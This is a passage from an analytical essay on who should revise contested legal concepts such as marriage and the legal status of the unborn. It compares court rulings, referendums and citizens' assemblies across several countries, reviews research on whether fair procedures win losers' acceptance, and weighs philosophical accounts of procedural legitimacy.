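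Both sides had some reason to complain. Many of those who voted for the old definition presumably wanted the state not to call these unions marriages at all, but only the Code stayed as it was. Same-sex couples got a statute of their own, the sort of arrangement Sachs had warned might reproduce their exclusion. South Africa also has a separate statute, but it is open to every couple. Still, Taiwan's legislators found the one course that obeyed the judges and respected the voters' literal answers, and couples could marry on the day the judges had promised.

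### What each vote can show

In none of these votes did the winning side have the support of most people entitled to vote.

| Vote | Winning answer | Share of votes | Turnout | Share of all eligible voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, May 2015 | Yes to same-sex marriage | 62% | 61% | 37% |
| Slovenia, December 2015 | No to the new law | 64% | 36% | 23% |
| Australia, 2017 | Yes to same-sex marriage | 62% | 80% | 49% |
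| Taiwan, 2018 | Yes to man and woman only in the Code | 72% | 55% | 39% |
| Ireland, March 2024 | No to "durable relationships" | 68% | 44% | 30% |

This is ordinary in democratic votes, and people who stay home have had the chance to refuse. But it should discourage either side from saying that "the people" have defined marriage. Slovenia's result was especially weak evidence of what the public wanted, since fewer than one in four eligible voters rejected the law.

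The next table applies the four tests to each route as these countries used it.

| Route | Reason-giving | Incrementalism | Reversibility | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court alone (United States) | Partial: published reasons, but none for stopping at two people | Weak: one ruling changed the law in every remaining state | Weak: needs a new ruling or a constitutional amendment | Weak: no national vote, and many states had chosen the old definition |
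| Court with a deadline (South Africa) | Strong: full reasons, and an answer to the complaint about consultation | Strong: followed years of rulings and laws on same-sex partners | Partial: Parliament can change the form but not withdraw equality | Partial: legislators chose the form but could not refuse |
| Popular vote on a principle or statute (Australia, Slovenia in 2015) | Partial: campaigners argued, but voters gave no reasons | Partial: couples already had some legal rights, but the vote was all or nothing | Strong: a legislature can return to the question | Partial: a real chance to refuse, but no extra say for those with most to lose |
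| Assembly, then referendum (Ireland in 2015) | Strong: both sides answered questions before the campaign began | Strong: civil partnership and a law on children came first | Partial: only another referendum can undo it | Strong: voters approved the exact wording, though the minority had no extra votes |
| Court, referendums, then a separate statute (Taiwan) | Partial: the court explained itself, but the statute's title avoids the subject | Strong: a separate law, which legislators later widened | Partial: the details are easy to change, the right is not | Partial: followed the voters' words but probably not their aim |

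Ireland's 2015 process scores best. Its 2024 referendum followed the same route but would score much lower, so the scores depend heavily on how carefully people carry out the procedure. The scores also shouldn't be added up, because someone who thinks the American exclusion was a grave and continuing harm, for example, will not count the Court's speed against it. The table also leaves out what happens when voters say No. If Ireland's voters had done so in 2015, an excellent process would have left same-sex couples with only civil partnership.

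### Should a minority's standing depend on a vote?

Kennedy thought not, and quoted an earlier decision in which the Court said that fundamental rights "may not be submitted to vote". He also described the harm done by judicial caution. In 1986, in *Bowers v. Hardwick*, the Court upheld a law that made gay sex a crime, and it did not overrule that decision until 2003. People suffered under such laws in the meantime, although the dissenting judges in 1986 already had the facts and principles needed to decide correctly.

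Holding a vote can also cause harm in itself. Gay and lesbian Australians spent two months listening to their neighbours discuss whether they should be allowed to marry. Foye (2017), in *Same Sex Marriage Postal Survey Results Announced*, mentions reports of increased demand on mental health groups during the campaign. These reports don't measure how much harm the vote did, but heterosexual voters didn't have to defend their own marriages. A small group doesn't have enough votes to win by itself, so it has to ask for the goodwill of people who will lose nothing by refusing.

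Roberts had a good reply to Kennedy's quotation. Everyone agreed that Americans had a right to marry, but they disagreed about whether it covered two men or two women. Saying that rights are not subject to a vote assumes that it did. Judges who discover new rights can also hurt the weak. In *Dred Scott* (1857) the Court struck down a limit on slavery in the name of slaveholders' property rights, and in *Lochner* (1905) a limit on bakers' working hours in the name of freedom of contract. Unlike judges, legislators can also bargain over details. According to Roberts, every state that adopted same-sex marriage democratically had included some accommodation for religious practice. He also predicted that people who lost a vote would accept the result more readily than people overruled by a court.

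But sending the question to the voters isn't neutral either. It assumes that the majority is entitled to refuse, which the minority denies. Under Roberts's approach, a couple in Tennessee would have to go on persuading their neighbours without knowing how long it would take. April DeBoer and Jayne Rowse in Michigan were raising children while they waited.

The strength of his objection therefore depends on what voters or their representatives have already agreed to. South Africa's constitution expressly forbids unfair discrimination on the ground of sexual orientation. Elected representatives adopted that general rule in 1996, and the judges in *Fourie* applied it to marriage. The American judges had only the words "liberty" and "equal protection", from an amendment ratified in 1868. Every state then limited marriage to one man and one woman, as Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out in his own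 dissent. A general promise of equality can cover cases its drafters never considered, but the less specific it is, the more the judges are deciding for themselves.

On balance, a minority should not have to win a vote to receive a status that everyone else already has. Opponents of same-sex marriage lose much less when a court rules against them than same-sex couples do when they lose a referendum, and a court at least has to answer the couples' arguments. Elected representatives have a much better claim to decide how the law should include these couples. South Africa and Taiwan divided the question between courts and legislatures in roughly this way. Where a constitution requires a referendum, as in Ireland, the minority should at least get a hearing like the Convention's.

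### Obergefell and Japan at the end of 2026

*Obergefell* is still the law. In November 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal from Kim Davis, a former Kentucky county clerk who had denied marriage licences to same-sex couples and asked the Court to overrule *Obergefell*. Human Rights Campaign's *Months After SCOTUS Refuses to Revisit Marriage Equality* marked the ruling's eleventh anniversary the following June. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so another petitioner can still ask the Court to overrule the ruling.

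Opponents of *Obergefell* want to overturn it. Miller (2026), in *Obergefell v. Hodges Should Be Overturned*, calls the decision one of the most "egregious" examples of judicial activism in modern history, echoing the word the *Dobbs* majority used for *Roe*. According to Talking Points Memo's *In SCOTUS Anti-Trans Decision, Christian Right Sees Path to Ending Obergefell*, religious conservatives welcomed two 2026 rulings against transgender athletes as a first step toward that goal.

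If *Obergefell* were overturned, old bans on same-sex marriage would come back into force in many states. Rubin (2025), in *Here's where same-sex marriage would be banned without Obergefell*, counted 32 states that still had a ban in June 2025. Of these, 24 had both a statute and a constitutional amendment, three had only an amendment and five had only a statute. About 60 per cent of LGBTQ+ adults lived in states where access to marriage would change. Under the 2022 Respect for Marriage Act, those states would still have to recognise marriages from elsewhere, but they could stop issuing licences to same-sex couples. A same-sex couple in Texas might then have to travel to New Mexico to marry.

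*Obergefell* is much safer than *Roe* was by the *Dobbs* majority's standard of concrete reliance. Hundreds of thousands of same-sex couples had married even before the 2015 decision, and spouses have since bought houses, adopted children and arranged pensions in reliance on it. But judges could protect existing marriages while allowing states to refuse new ones, as happened in California after Proposition 8.

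Japan is the only member of the Group of Seven that does not recognise same-sex marriage. Six lawsuits have reached its Supreme Court, and News On Japan's *Same-Sex Couples Await Landmark Supreme Court Ruling* reports that a decision is expected as early as 2027. Five high courts found the exclusion of same-sex couples from marriage unconstitutional. The sixth, in Tokyo, upheld it in November 2025 (Ellerton, 2026, *Historic ruling in Japan*).

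On 1 December 2026 a family court in Amagasaki, near Osaka, ordered the city's mayor to accept the marriage certificate of Rei and Coralie Watanabe-Prosper, a same-sex couple who had married in France in 2018. The mayor had refused it, saying "In Japan, marriage is between a man and a woman" (The Straits Times, *Japan court recognises same-sex marriage of couple wed in France*, 2026). According to Reuters's *'Groundbreaking' Japan court ruling recognises overseas same-sex marriage* (2026), the judge reasoned that because public acceptance was growing, the definition of marriage should now include same-sex unions. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the city was considering an appeal. The government maintains that the constitution, which refers to "both sexes", does not anticipate such marriages.

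This step was very small and easy to reverse, but the reason for it is fragile. Like the English judges who decided that Olive Fox was family, the Amagasaki judge treated a change in public attitudes as a change in what a word covers. That makes a minority's standing depend on majority opinion without a vote, and if opinion turned, a later judge could use the same reasoning to narrow the definition again. The five high courts relied on the constitution instead, which gives Japan's Supreme Court a reason for widening marriage that would still hold if public support fell.

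## Does the procedure make people accept the result?

In his *Obergefell* dissent, Chief Justice Roberts predicted that people who lost a vote on marriage would accept the result more readily than people overruled by a court. Researchers have tested predictions of this kind, mostly on other subjects, such as school rules, basic income and membership of the European Union. Their results suggest that procedure affects acceptance, but usually less than whether people got what they wanted.

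### Fair treatment and the preferred outcome

The American psychologist Tom Tyler is the best-known defender of the view that people accept authority because it treats them fairly. Tyler (2015) argues that police officers gain legitimacy by giving people a voice, deciding neutrally, showing respect and acting from motives people can trust. In *Governing amid Diversity*, he applied the idea to government and asked whether people of different ethnicities, incomes and ideologies all judge a government partly by how fairly it makes decisions.

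People's idea of a fair procedure overlaps with the four tests. Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* discusses six criteria proposed by the psychologist Gerald Leventhal: consistency, lack of bias, accuracy, correctability, representation and ethicality. Correctability is close to reversibility, and representation covers part of what the consent test requires.

Much of the evidence for Tyler's view comes from surveys of people who had dealt with the police or the courts. Those who thought the procedure was fair were more willing to accept the decision. But winning a case may also make people remember the judge as fairer, and a survey taken afterwards cannot easily separate the two effects.

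To separate the effect of the procedure from that of the result, political scientists in Sweden varied both in 27 experiments, published in 2019. In 18 of these, participants read about an imaginary decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. In the other nine, the researchers gave each school class real money, about $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. Depending on the experiment, the decision was made by experts, by representatives or by direct vote.

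Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance about twice as much as the better procedure did. Direct votes raised acceptance somewhat, but it rarely mattered whether experts or elected representatives decided. Most participants were teenagers, so the researchers repeated the test with 1,001 Swedish adults, using a proposed local ban on begging. The outcome again had a large effect. Holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to councillors had a small effect that could have been due to chance.

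These results are compatible with Tyler's. People who thought a procedure fair did accept its result more readily, but in 25 of the 27 experiments they also thought it fairer when they had won. A good procedure also raises acceptance less than it raises perceived fairness. If a referendum raises people's rating of fairness by one point, and each extra point of fairness raises acceptance by half a point, the referendum raises acceptance by only half a point. Winning raises the fairness rating too, but it also gives people a direct reason to accept the decision.

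The experiments measured people's reactions to a single decision, immediately after they learned of it. The researchers acknowledge that fair procedures may build trust in authorities over many years, which would matter more to a supreme court than the reaction to any one judgment.

### Do good reasons win over the losers?

Robinson and Evans (2025), in *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?*, studied something close to the reason-giving test. They showed 861 Americans a video of a police chase that ended when an officer ran the driver off the road, followed by a news story quoting the court's opinion. Some participants read that the driver had won and others that the police had. Half read an opinion that called the case difficult and acknowledged a good point on the losing side, while the rest read one that called the answer obvious. A second experiment,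 with 1,785 people, used a protest outside an abortion clinic.

Even-handed reasons raised the court's fairness rating by about 5 per cent in the first experiment and 3 per cent in the second. Agreeing with the result raised it by 20 and 33 per cent. The style of the opinion had no detectable effect on people's general support for courts. When participants were asked questions to check whether they had noticed the style, about a third of the answers were wrong, and the effect on fairness was larger among those who had noticed. But the comparison favoured the even-handed opinion because the alternative was openly dismissive.

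Explaining a decision in person may help politicians get it accepted. In research by Esaiasson and colleagues, politicians who listened to citizens and explained a decision gained more acceptance than those who followed majority opinion. But citizens who did not get the decision they wanted found it hard to believe that anyone had listened.

Reason-giving is still useful. A couple refused a marriage licence can use a court's reasons in an appeal, even if those reasons do not make them feel any better. But a well-written opinion will probably not calm the court's opponents.

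### How big a majority, and who lost?

People are less willing to accept a narrow referendum result than a decisive one, even though the two may be equally valid in law. *How turnout, majority size and outcome affect whether citizens think the result of an EU referendum should be implemented* (Arnesen, 2019) describes an experiment in which Norwegians considered imaginary referendums on joining the European Union. The share who thought the government should follow the result ranged from about a quarter to almost everyone, depending on the turnout, the margin and whether they liked the result. Losers wanted a larger majority than winners did before they would treat the result as a mandate.

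*Beyond the Ballot* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) found similar effects of margin and turnout in seven European countries, along with a bias towards the status quo. *The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule* (Arnesen) reports the same bias among 17,956 people in six countries. People accept a change they oppose less readily than they accept keeping things as they are. If this holds for marriage, a referendum that widens the definition by a few points will leave more resentment than one that keeps the old definition by the same margin. That gives reformers a practical reason to seek a large majority, but it doesn't mean that same-sex couples owe their opponents one.

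In a 2019 experiment in Ireland, researchers randomly assigned 2,146 people to win or lose each of three referendums. Each additional loss reduced acceptance, and losing all three made people think worse of the political system as a whole. A small minority whose rights keep returning to the ballot is especially likely to lose repeatedly.

### Citizens' assemblies

Ireland's 2015 process, in which an assembly's recommendation went to a referendum, did best on the four tests. Germann et al. (2022) examined in *Scaling Up* whether that combination also makes a loss easier to accept. They asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the state should pay everyone a basic income, then described an imaginary decision that went against each person's answer. Either parliament or voters made the decision, and in some versions a citizens' assembly had first made a recommendation, which the decision either followed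 or ignored.

When parliament decided without an assembly, the losers rated the fairness of the process at about 4.8 out of 10 and their willingness to accept the result at 5.6. The other arrangements changed these ratings as follows:

| Change to the procedure | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly added, and its advice followed | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Assembly added, and its advice ignored | +0.5 | +0.1 (could be chance) |
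| Referendum instead of parliament | +1.5 | +1.2 |

An assembly did most to help people on the losing side accept the result when it had also recommended against what they wanted. If it had sided with them and been ignored, it barely affected their acceptance. *Mini-Publics, Lack of Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* cites another study in which ignoring an assembly did more harm than never convening one. This makes the Irish government's 2024 decision to replace an assembly's wording on the family look unwise even on tactical grounds.

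The gain from a referendum gives Roberts some support, but this experiment compared a referendum with a parliament, not a court. The gain is also larger than the one among Swedish adults, which may be because the Irish experiment included only losers, who have more reason to care about procedure. The issues also differed. A basic income affects everyone, whereas a marriage referendum is, for most voters, about other people's status. The benefits of an assembly were concentrated among people who distrusted politicians.

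The evidence from real assemblies is mixed. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2025), in *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies*, surveyed 1,777 people in Luxembourg after an assembly of 100 people who lived or worked there had recommended stricter climate policies. For each extra point of agreement with five of the proposals, on a scale from 0 to 10, respondents were 0.88 of a point more willing to see them carried out. The two questions are so similar that some of this link is almost automatic. People's opinion of such assemblies made no clear difference overall, but opponents of the proposals accepted them more readily if they thought assemblies were fair. People who already trust public institutions may be more likely both to praise an assembly and to accept its advice, so this finding does not show that a better assembly would have persuaded the other opponents.

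Taking part in a procedure may do more to make people accept its result than reading about it. For *Losers' Consent in a Deliberative Assembly*, Blais, Daoust and colleagues questioned 101 members of an assembly in Longueuil, a suburb of Montreal, who spent a weekend in 2023 debating and voting on four changes to local elections. Fifty-nine lost at least one vote, yet losers were as satisfied with the proceedings as winners, and at least two-thirds of the losers on each question were very satisfied. But the members were volunteers with an unusual interest in politics, their votes were not binding, and few people feel as strongly about internet voting, one of the proposed changes, as they do about marriage.

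### Opinion after Obergefell

*The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) studied the American ruling as it happened. Before the decision, an experiment gave people different forecasts of it. More than 1,600 people took part, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Those who read that the Court would probably rule for same-sex marriage thought it had more support among other Americans, and became somewhat more favourable to it themselves.

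Tankard and Paluck also questioned 1,063 people five times before and after the real decision, and this time found only the first effect. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, participants' own opinions did not shift over the five months, but their estimate of other people's support rose sharply as soon as the Court ruled. This happened among both liberals and conservatives. Opponents may therefore have become quieter without becoming less opposed, like Betty, who stopped using a phrase in front of James but kept her views on immigration.

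Ofosu and colleagues (2019) instead studied anti-gay bias state by state over a longer period. Same-sex marriage was legal in 35 states before the Supreme Court ruled, and bias declined more sharply in states that had legalized it locally (McGill Reporter, *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*). In the other 15, according to Inverse, bias had been falling but rose after the ruling. Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, said their data could not explain the rise and that he suspected it had since faded.

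The comparison cannot establish that people resent a definition imposed from outside, though it is consistent with that explanation. As Roberts pointed out, voters or legislators had made the change in only a minority of states. Federal judges had ordered it in most of the others that had same-sex marriage, so "local" change was often imposed by a court too. The 15 remaining states were also more conservative to begin with, and might have reacted badly to the same change however it came about.

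The direction of causation is also uncertain. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* summarises American and European research in which attitudes were already improving before same-sex marriage became legal and improved much faster afterwards. The law may have caused the acceleration, or legislators and judges may have acted just before opinion would have shifted quickly anyway.

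Bishin and colleagues (2016) looked directly for a backlash, using online experiments and real political events, and found none, even among groups inclined to dislike gay people. *Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage* reviews work by Flores and Barclay, who distinguish four possible responses to a new marriage law. Opinion may turn against the minority (backlash), move in its favour (legitimacy), split further (polarization) or stay much the same because the law only reflects it (consensus). The review concludes that research mostly supports the legitimacy response. "Legitimacy" here means only that a law moves opinion in the minority's favour, which it could do even if nobody had the right to make it.

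Some of these findings are compatible, since Tankard and Paluck measured views on marriage over five months, while Ofosu and colleagues measured bias over years. A national average can also hide opposite changes. If bias falls by one point among 70 per cent of people and rises by two points among the other 30 per cent, the average falls by only 0.1 points. The disagreement about backlash is harder to resolve. An experiment can show how people react to a piece of news, but not how they react to living in a state that has lost a long fight over marriage. A comparison of states includes that experience but cannot separate its effects from those of other differences between the states. The best-supported conclusion is that any backlash was limited to some places and probably brief.

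### What it costs to ask

Experiments on acceptance usually study the losing side, but a vote can also harm a minority that goes on to win. Verrelli and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than a thousand lesbian, gay and bisexual Australians during the 2017 postal survey on same-sex marriage. Those who more often saw messages opposing same-sex marriage reported more distress, and the link was weaker for people whose family and friends supported the change. People who were already distressed may have noticed hostile messages more, so the study cannot show how much of the distress the campaign caused. Its findings are consistent with the reports of increased demand on mental health groups.

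Waiting can also do harm. According to *Beyond Legal Recognition*, before *Obergefell* LGBQ+ people in American states with equal marriage rights reported less distress and better health than those in states without them. *Preference about Laws for the Legal Recognition of Same-Sex Relationships*, a study of Taiwan's referendums, cites research linking marriage bans to higher rates of psychiatric disorders among lesbian, gay and bisexual people. These comparisons are weakened by the other ways in which tolerant states differ, but they make it hard to argue that a long delay is gentler.

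If a government holds a vote to make opponents accept the result, the opponents get most of the benefit, while the minority suffers most of the harm from the campaign. In the Irish experiment, the benefit was about one point in ten, and the decision was imaginary. A government that wants this benefit could reduce the harm by keeping the campaign short and funding support services in advance. It could also consider whether a parliamentary vote, after a hearing like the Irish Convention's, would achieve nearly as much.

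### Acceptance and the right to rule

Legitimacy requires that people have reason to accept a decision, but these studies measure only whether they do accept it. Many white Southerners refused to accept the 1954 ruling against segregated schools, but it was no less binding. People who get the result they want accept almost any procedure, so their approval is weak evidence that the procedure was fair.

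If acceptance were enough, a government could also gain legitimacy by deception. It could secretly fill a citizens' assembly with its supporters, and if nobody found out, the losers might accept the result as readily as if members had been chosen by lot. Robinson and Evans cite critics who raise a related worry about procedural justice in policing, that officials may learn to sound fair to quiet complaints about real injustice. Robinson and Evans find their own results somewhat reassuring, because even-handed language did so little to win over people who disliked the outcome.

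Acceptance still matters, because a law that many people ignore gives a couple little security. If two procedures are equally fair, there is good reason to choose the one whose losers are more likely to comply. Roberts used a prediction about compliance to help decide who should define marriage, so he also needed to show that the majority had the right to refuse.

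## Can a fair procedure legitimate a mistaken revision?

Irish voters have decided twice, by the same procedure, whether their constitution should protect the unborn, and they gave opposite answers. In September 1983 they added a clause in which the state acknowledged "the right to life of the unborn" and promised to defend it, with due regard to the mother's equal right to life. The clause passed by 841,233 votes to 416,136, with 66.9 per cent in favour (referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution Bill, 1982*). In May 2018 voters replaced it with a sentence that lets the legislature regulate abortion. That change passed by 1,429,981 votes to 723,632, with 66.4 per cent in favour (referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-sixth Amendment of the Constitution Bill 2018*).

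Campaigners had sought the 1983 clause because they feared that Irish judges would follow *Roe v. Wade*. Some judges had suggested that the constitution already protected the unborn, but *The Primacy of Democracy over Natural Law in Irish Abortion Law* (1999) explains that no court had needed to decide the point. The clause had wide effects. For example, the Supreme Court relied on it to stop two Dublin clinics from helping women arrange abortions abroad.

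Voters in 2018 could support repeal without believing that a fetus has no moral standing. Two months earlier, the Supreme Court had held that the clause contained all the constitutional rights the unborn had, but it added that other laws still protected their interests (The Irish Times' *Judgment removes uncertainty about constitutional status of unborn*). Still, the 1983 majority thought the constitution should give a fetus a right to life equal to its mother's, and the 2018 majority thought it should not. Ireland changed a great deal in those 35 years, but hardly in ways that would alter what people owe to a fetus. So at least one majority was mistaken, whatever one thinks about abortion. Could both decisions still have been legitimate?

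### Cakes, trials and bets

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999) compares three ways a procedure can lead to a just result. Suppose several people want to share a cake equally. If one of them cuts it and takes the last piece, he will cut equal pieces to get the largest share he can. Everyone knows beforehand what a fair division is, and the procedure reliably produces it. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice and thinks it is rare in matters of practical importance.

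A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice. It has a standard for the correct verdict that is independent of the procedure, because the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the crime. But no rules of evidence can guarantee that result, and an innocent man may go to prison even if everyone in the courtroom does their job properly.

Pure procedural justice has no standard for a fair outcome independent of the procedure. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the resulting distribution of money is fair, whoever wins. But they must actually make the bets, and nobody may take your money just because you could have lost it in a fair game.

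Some decisions about concepts resemble the bets. A country needs to fix the age at which people become adults, and within reasonable limits, any age is acceptable until the legislature picks one. But few people think of "person" this way. People who believe that a fetus has a right to life don't think it lost that right in May 2018, and people who disagree don't think it had the right for the previous 35 years. Both see the referendum as more like a trial, which can reach the wrong answer. Revising a value concept is therefore usually a case of imperfect procedural justice, even if some details, such as how much notice a couple must give before a wedding, are matters of convention.

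Rawls describes a democratic constitution as a just but imperfect procedure, because majorities make mistakes through ignorance or self-interest. He still thinks citizens of a nearly just society normally have a duty to comply with unjust laws, because they have a duty to support just institutions and no workable procedure would always decide in their favour. But he doubts that this duty binds minorities who have suffered injustice for many years, and he says nobody has to acquiesce in the denial of basic liberties.

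### Deciding when people disagree

Pure proceduralists go further than Rawls and hold that a law is morally justified simply because people adopted it by the right procedure. The Irish Supreme Court took a similar view of legal validity in 1995. According to *The Primacy of Democracy over Natural Law in Irish Abortion Law*, it held that the people could amend the constitution even in ways contrary to natural law, the moral order that Catholic tradition places above human law.

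The best argument for this position is that citizens should determine the content of the laws in a democracy, and theorists have no special right to overrule them. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* presents this argument fairly before rejecting it. On this view, a philosopher who says that no vote may touch the right to life of the unborn, or a woman's right to end her pregnancy, is settling in advance what citizens disagree about.

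But majority rule also needs a moral defence. Its supporters usually appeal to the equality of persons, and some majority decisions violate that principle. Gutmann and Thompson (2002), in *Pourquoi la démocratie délibérative est-elle différente ?*, accuse pure proceduralists of relying on substantive values while presenting them as conditions of a fair process. Free political speech may well be such a condition. No plausible account of a fair vote requires freedom of religion, yet a democratic theory that failed to protect it would be inadequate. Agreeing on a procedure may not be much easier than agreeing on substance. Thompson and Guttmann, in *The purpose of deliberative democracy, part 1*, observe that people who argue about procedure are usually arguing about substance too.

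In Waldron's version of proceduralism, a majority decision can be binding even when it is wrong. *Law and Disagreement* (1999) starts from the fact that people need a common decision but disagree in good faith about what it should be, and even about which rights they have. There may be a correct answer, but appealing to it can't settle the disagreement, because each side believes its own answer is correct. A majority vote at least gives each person's view equal weight. If only correct laws were binding, each person would obey only the laws they agreed with, and there would be no common decision.

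On this view, an Irish woman who voted against the 1983 clause was outvoted but not treated as an inferior, and she could try to win a later vote. Younger women were in a worse position because they had never voted on the clause. By May 2018 this group included every woman under 52, and so almost every woman in Ireland who could become pregnant. The rule was therefore tolerable partly because the question could be reopened.

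Waldron's argument is strong when people agree about whose views should have equal weight, but weaker when they are revising the concept that determines whose views count. An opponent of abortion can accept that a vote on abortion treated every adult equally and still object that it gave no weight to fetuses, who they believe have the most at stake.

### Procedures that are usually right

The philosopher David Estlund argues that people want more from a procedure than equal treatment. If fairness were all that mattered, he says, we could decide by tossing a coin, which favours nobody. People prefer a vote after a debate because they expect the reasons given to affect the result.

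*Democratic Authority* (2008) defends epistemic proceduralism, Estlund's view that a law has authority because the procedure that produced it tends to make better decisions than chance would. The claim that the procedure has this tendency must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view. A mistaken law can therefore still have authority. Estlund does not conclude that the wisest people should rule, because reasonable people can dispute who the wisest are, and because knowing the right answer doesn't give someone authority over others.

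His main analogy is a jury. Suppose a jury convicts an innocent woman after a properly conducted trial. Her jailer should not simply release her, even if he doubts the verdict. Likewise, if the jury acquits a guilty man, his victims may not punish him themselves. We would think differently if the jurors had decided by tossing a coin. Even a mistaken verdict matters because jurors who listen to evidence and argue about it are right often enough.

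In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed how a group can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers. If each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority will be right only about 16 per cent of the time. Adding voters makes the majority more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second.

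Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to satisfy when people are judging with a shared concept. Suppose the concept is sound for three questions in four, and each voter then has a 0.6 probability of being right. For the remaining question it is defective, and the probability falls to 0.4. Averaged over all four questions, each voter is still right 55 per cent of the time, but the majority does much worse than Condorcet's calculation would suggest:

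| Voters | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 55% of the time | 84% | 99.9% |
| Independent, each right 45% of the time | 16% | 0.1% |
| Sharing a concept that is sound for three questions in four | 74% | 75% |

Adding voters cannot raise the last figure above 75 per cent, because when the concept misleads one of them it tends to mislead them all. In 1850 most English people had been taught that a woman gave her husband permanent consent to sex by marrying him. Asking 1,001 of them whether a husband could rape his wife would have been hardly more informative than asking 101. Finding a few people with a different idea of marriage would have been better.

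Ireland's referendums show that Condorcet's assumptions can fail. If voters had satisfied them in both years, the majorities of 425,097 and 706,349 votes would almost certainly both have been right, which is impossible because they took opposite sides.

Estlund rejects Condorcet's theorem as a basis for democratic authority, so this does not refute him. But the jury analogy has a related weakness. We can sometimes check a jury's verdict, for example with a DNA test, but no test can settle which Irish majority was right about the unborn. Nobody can therefore show both sides that referendums do better than chance on such questions. Estlund could reply that democracies have a good general record of avoiding disasters such as famine, but that record is a better reason to obey a tax law or a safety rule than to trust a majority about what a person is.

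### Authority as a service

Raz does not think a fair procedure is enough to give anyone authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that an authority's job is to help people act on reasons they already have. Its directives normally bind someone if she would follow those reasons better by obeying than by relying on her own judgement. For example, most of us do better to accept a regulator's decision about which drugs are safe than to study the trials ourselves. An expert pharmacologist may not do better by deferring, so the regulator may have authority over most of us but not over her.

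Raz accepts that a mistaken directive can bind, because an authority would be useless if we had to check each decision before obeying it. He suggests that clear mistakes may be an exception, and distinguishes them from large ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, we can see at once that the sum is wrong, though perhaps only slightly. Another sum may be wrong by thousands, but we would have to redo the addition to find the mistake.

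Raz's account supports much of the practical rule based on a revised concept, but it doesn't always give people a reason to defer to the voters' moral opinion. A hospital needs one rule about when doctors may end a pregnancy, and its staff will usually coordinate better by following the law than by each following their own judgment. But a doctor who has thought hard about the moral status of a fetus has little reason to expect a referendum to judge it better than she can. Raz's account also implies that a dictator who issued equally helpful directives could have the same authority as a vote, which overlooks a complaint people have against a dictator but not against fellow citizens who outvote them.

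### Limits on what a procedure can justify

Gutmann and Thompson want both a fair process and limits on its results. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, they argue that no method of decision can justify everything it produces, and that none could justify a war of aggression, for example. The mutually acceptable reasons they require could rarely support an unjust law. Basic liberties such as freedom of religion, and protection from racial discrimination, therefore need securing along with the right to vote, and deliberation doesn't make it permissible to violate them.

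Gutmann and Thompson distinguish such violations from disagreements in which neither side's view can reasonably be rejected. Abortion, which they describe as a conflict between life and liberty, seems to belong here. On this reading, both Irish referendums fell within the limits, and most citizens had reason to accept both results as binding. A mistaken revision can therefore be legitimate. Women whose health the 1983 clause endangered had less reason to accept it, since they bore the physical risks of what may have been a mistake. People on each side will also say that the other side's victory took away a basic right. Gutmann and Thompson accept that citizens must keep arguing about what the limits are, so a majority can be wrong about those too.

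Marques proposes a ban on "meaning perversions", a limit designed for revisions of meaning. Her causal definition covers revisions that make people worse off. Under her constitutive definition, a speaker claims to apply the values a word carries but erodes them by using it for something unsuitable. Soviet officials, for instance, used "free election" for a procedure in which voters received a ballot already filled in with a single name and dropped it in a box. They relied on people's respect for free elections to win acceptance for this procedure.

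*Dred Scott* is a good test of her proposal because the judges explained their decision at length. Dred Scott, an enslaved man, sued for his freedom after living in places where slavery was illegal. A federal court could hear the case only if he and his opponent were citizens of different states. In 1857 Chief Justice Roger Taney held that no Black American descended from slaves could be a "citizen" in the constitution's sense. He surveyed colonial statutes and conceded that the words "all men are created equal" in the Declaration of Independence seemed to include everyone, but he argued that the founders' behavior showed they could not have meant them that way. Justice Benjamin Curtis replied in dissent that free Black men had been citizens and voters in five states before the constitution was adopted.

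If Curtis was right, Taney narrowed the concept while claiming only to report it, which is enough to fail the reason-giving test. But even if the historical record had supported Taney, his judgment would still have denied millions of people any place in the political community because of their ancestry. Its worst fault was therefore the exclusion itself, which better historical research would not have corrected.

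The decision is clearly wrong under the causal definition, but read literally, the definition would also make justified changes wrong. For example, ending a husband's immunity for rape made some men worse off by exposing them to prison. People also need to agree on who can be harmed before they can apply the definition, and Irish voters disagreed about that.

The constitutive definition fits less neatly, because Taney withheld "citizen" from people who qualified rather than applying it to people who didn't. However, he also treated "citizens" and "the people of the United States" as synonyms, so that "the people" covered only some of the country's people. He used this reading to exclude about four million of them, while presenting it as faithful to a constitution made by the people. Marques counts similar uses of "the people" by demagogues as perversions.

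She thinks perversions in this second sense are not hard to recognise in advance, because the word plainly cannot fit. That is true of the Soviet ballots, but the error was not plain to Taney. As in the marriage dispute, each side can accuse the other of perverting a word, so her limit cannot replace a moral judgement.

A less disputable fault of *Dred Scott* is that the people it excluded had no fair way to contest it. The ruling denied Black Americans the standing to sue as citizens in federal court, and most of them could not vote either. Reversing it took a civil war and a constitutional amendment in 1868. This suggests a limit on fair procedures, which is that a revision should not take away people's standing to challenge it. Waldron's and Estlund's arguments both depend on citizens being able to take part, so neither gives the excluded people a reason to accept such a decision. The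 limit does not, however, protect infants, animals or fetuses, who could never have taken part.

### Complying with a concept without adopting it

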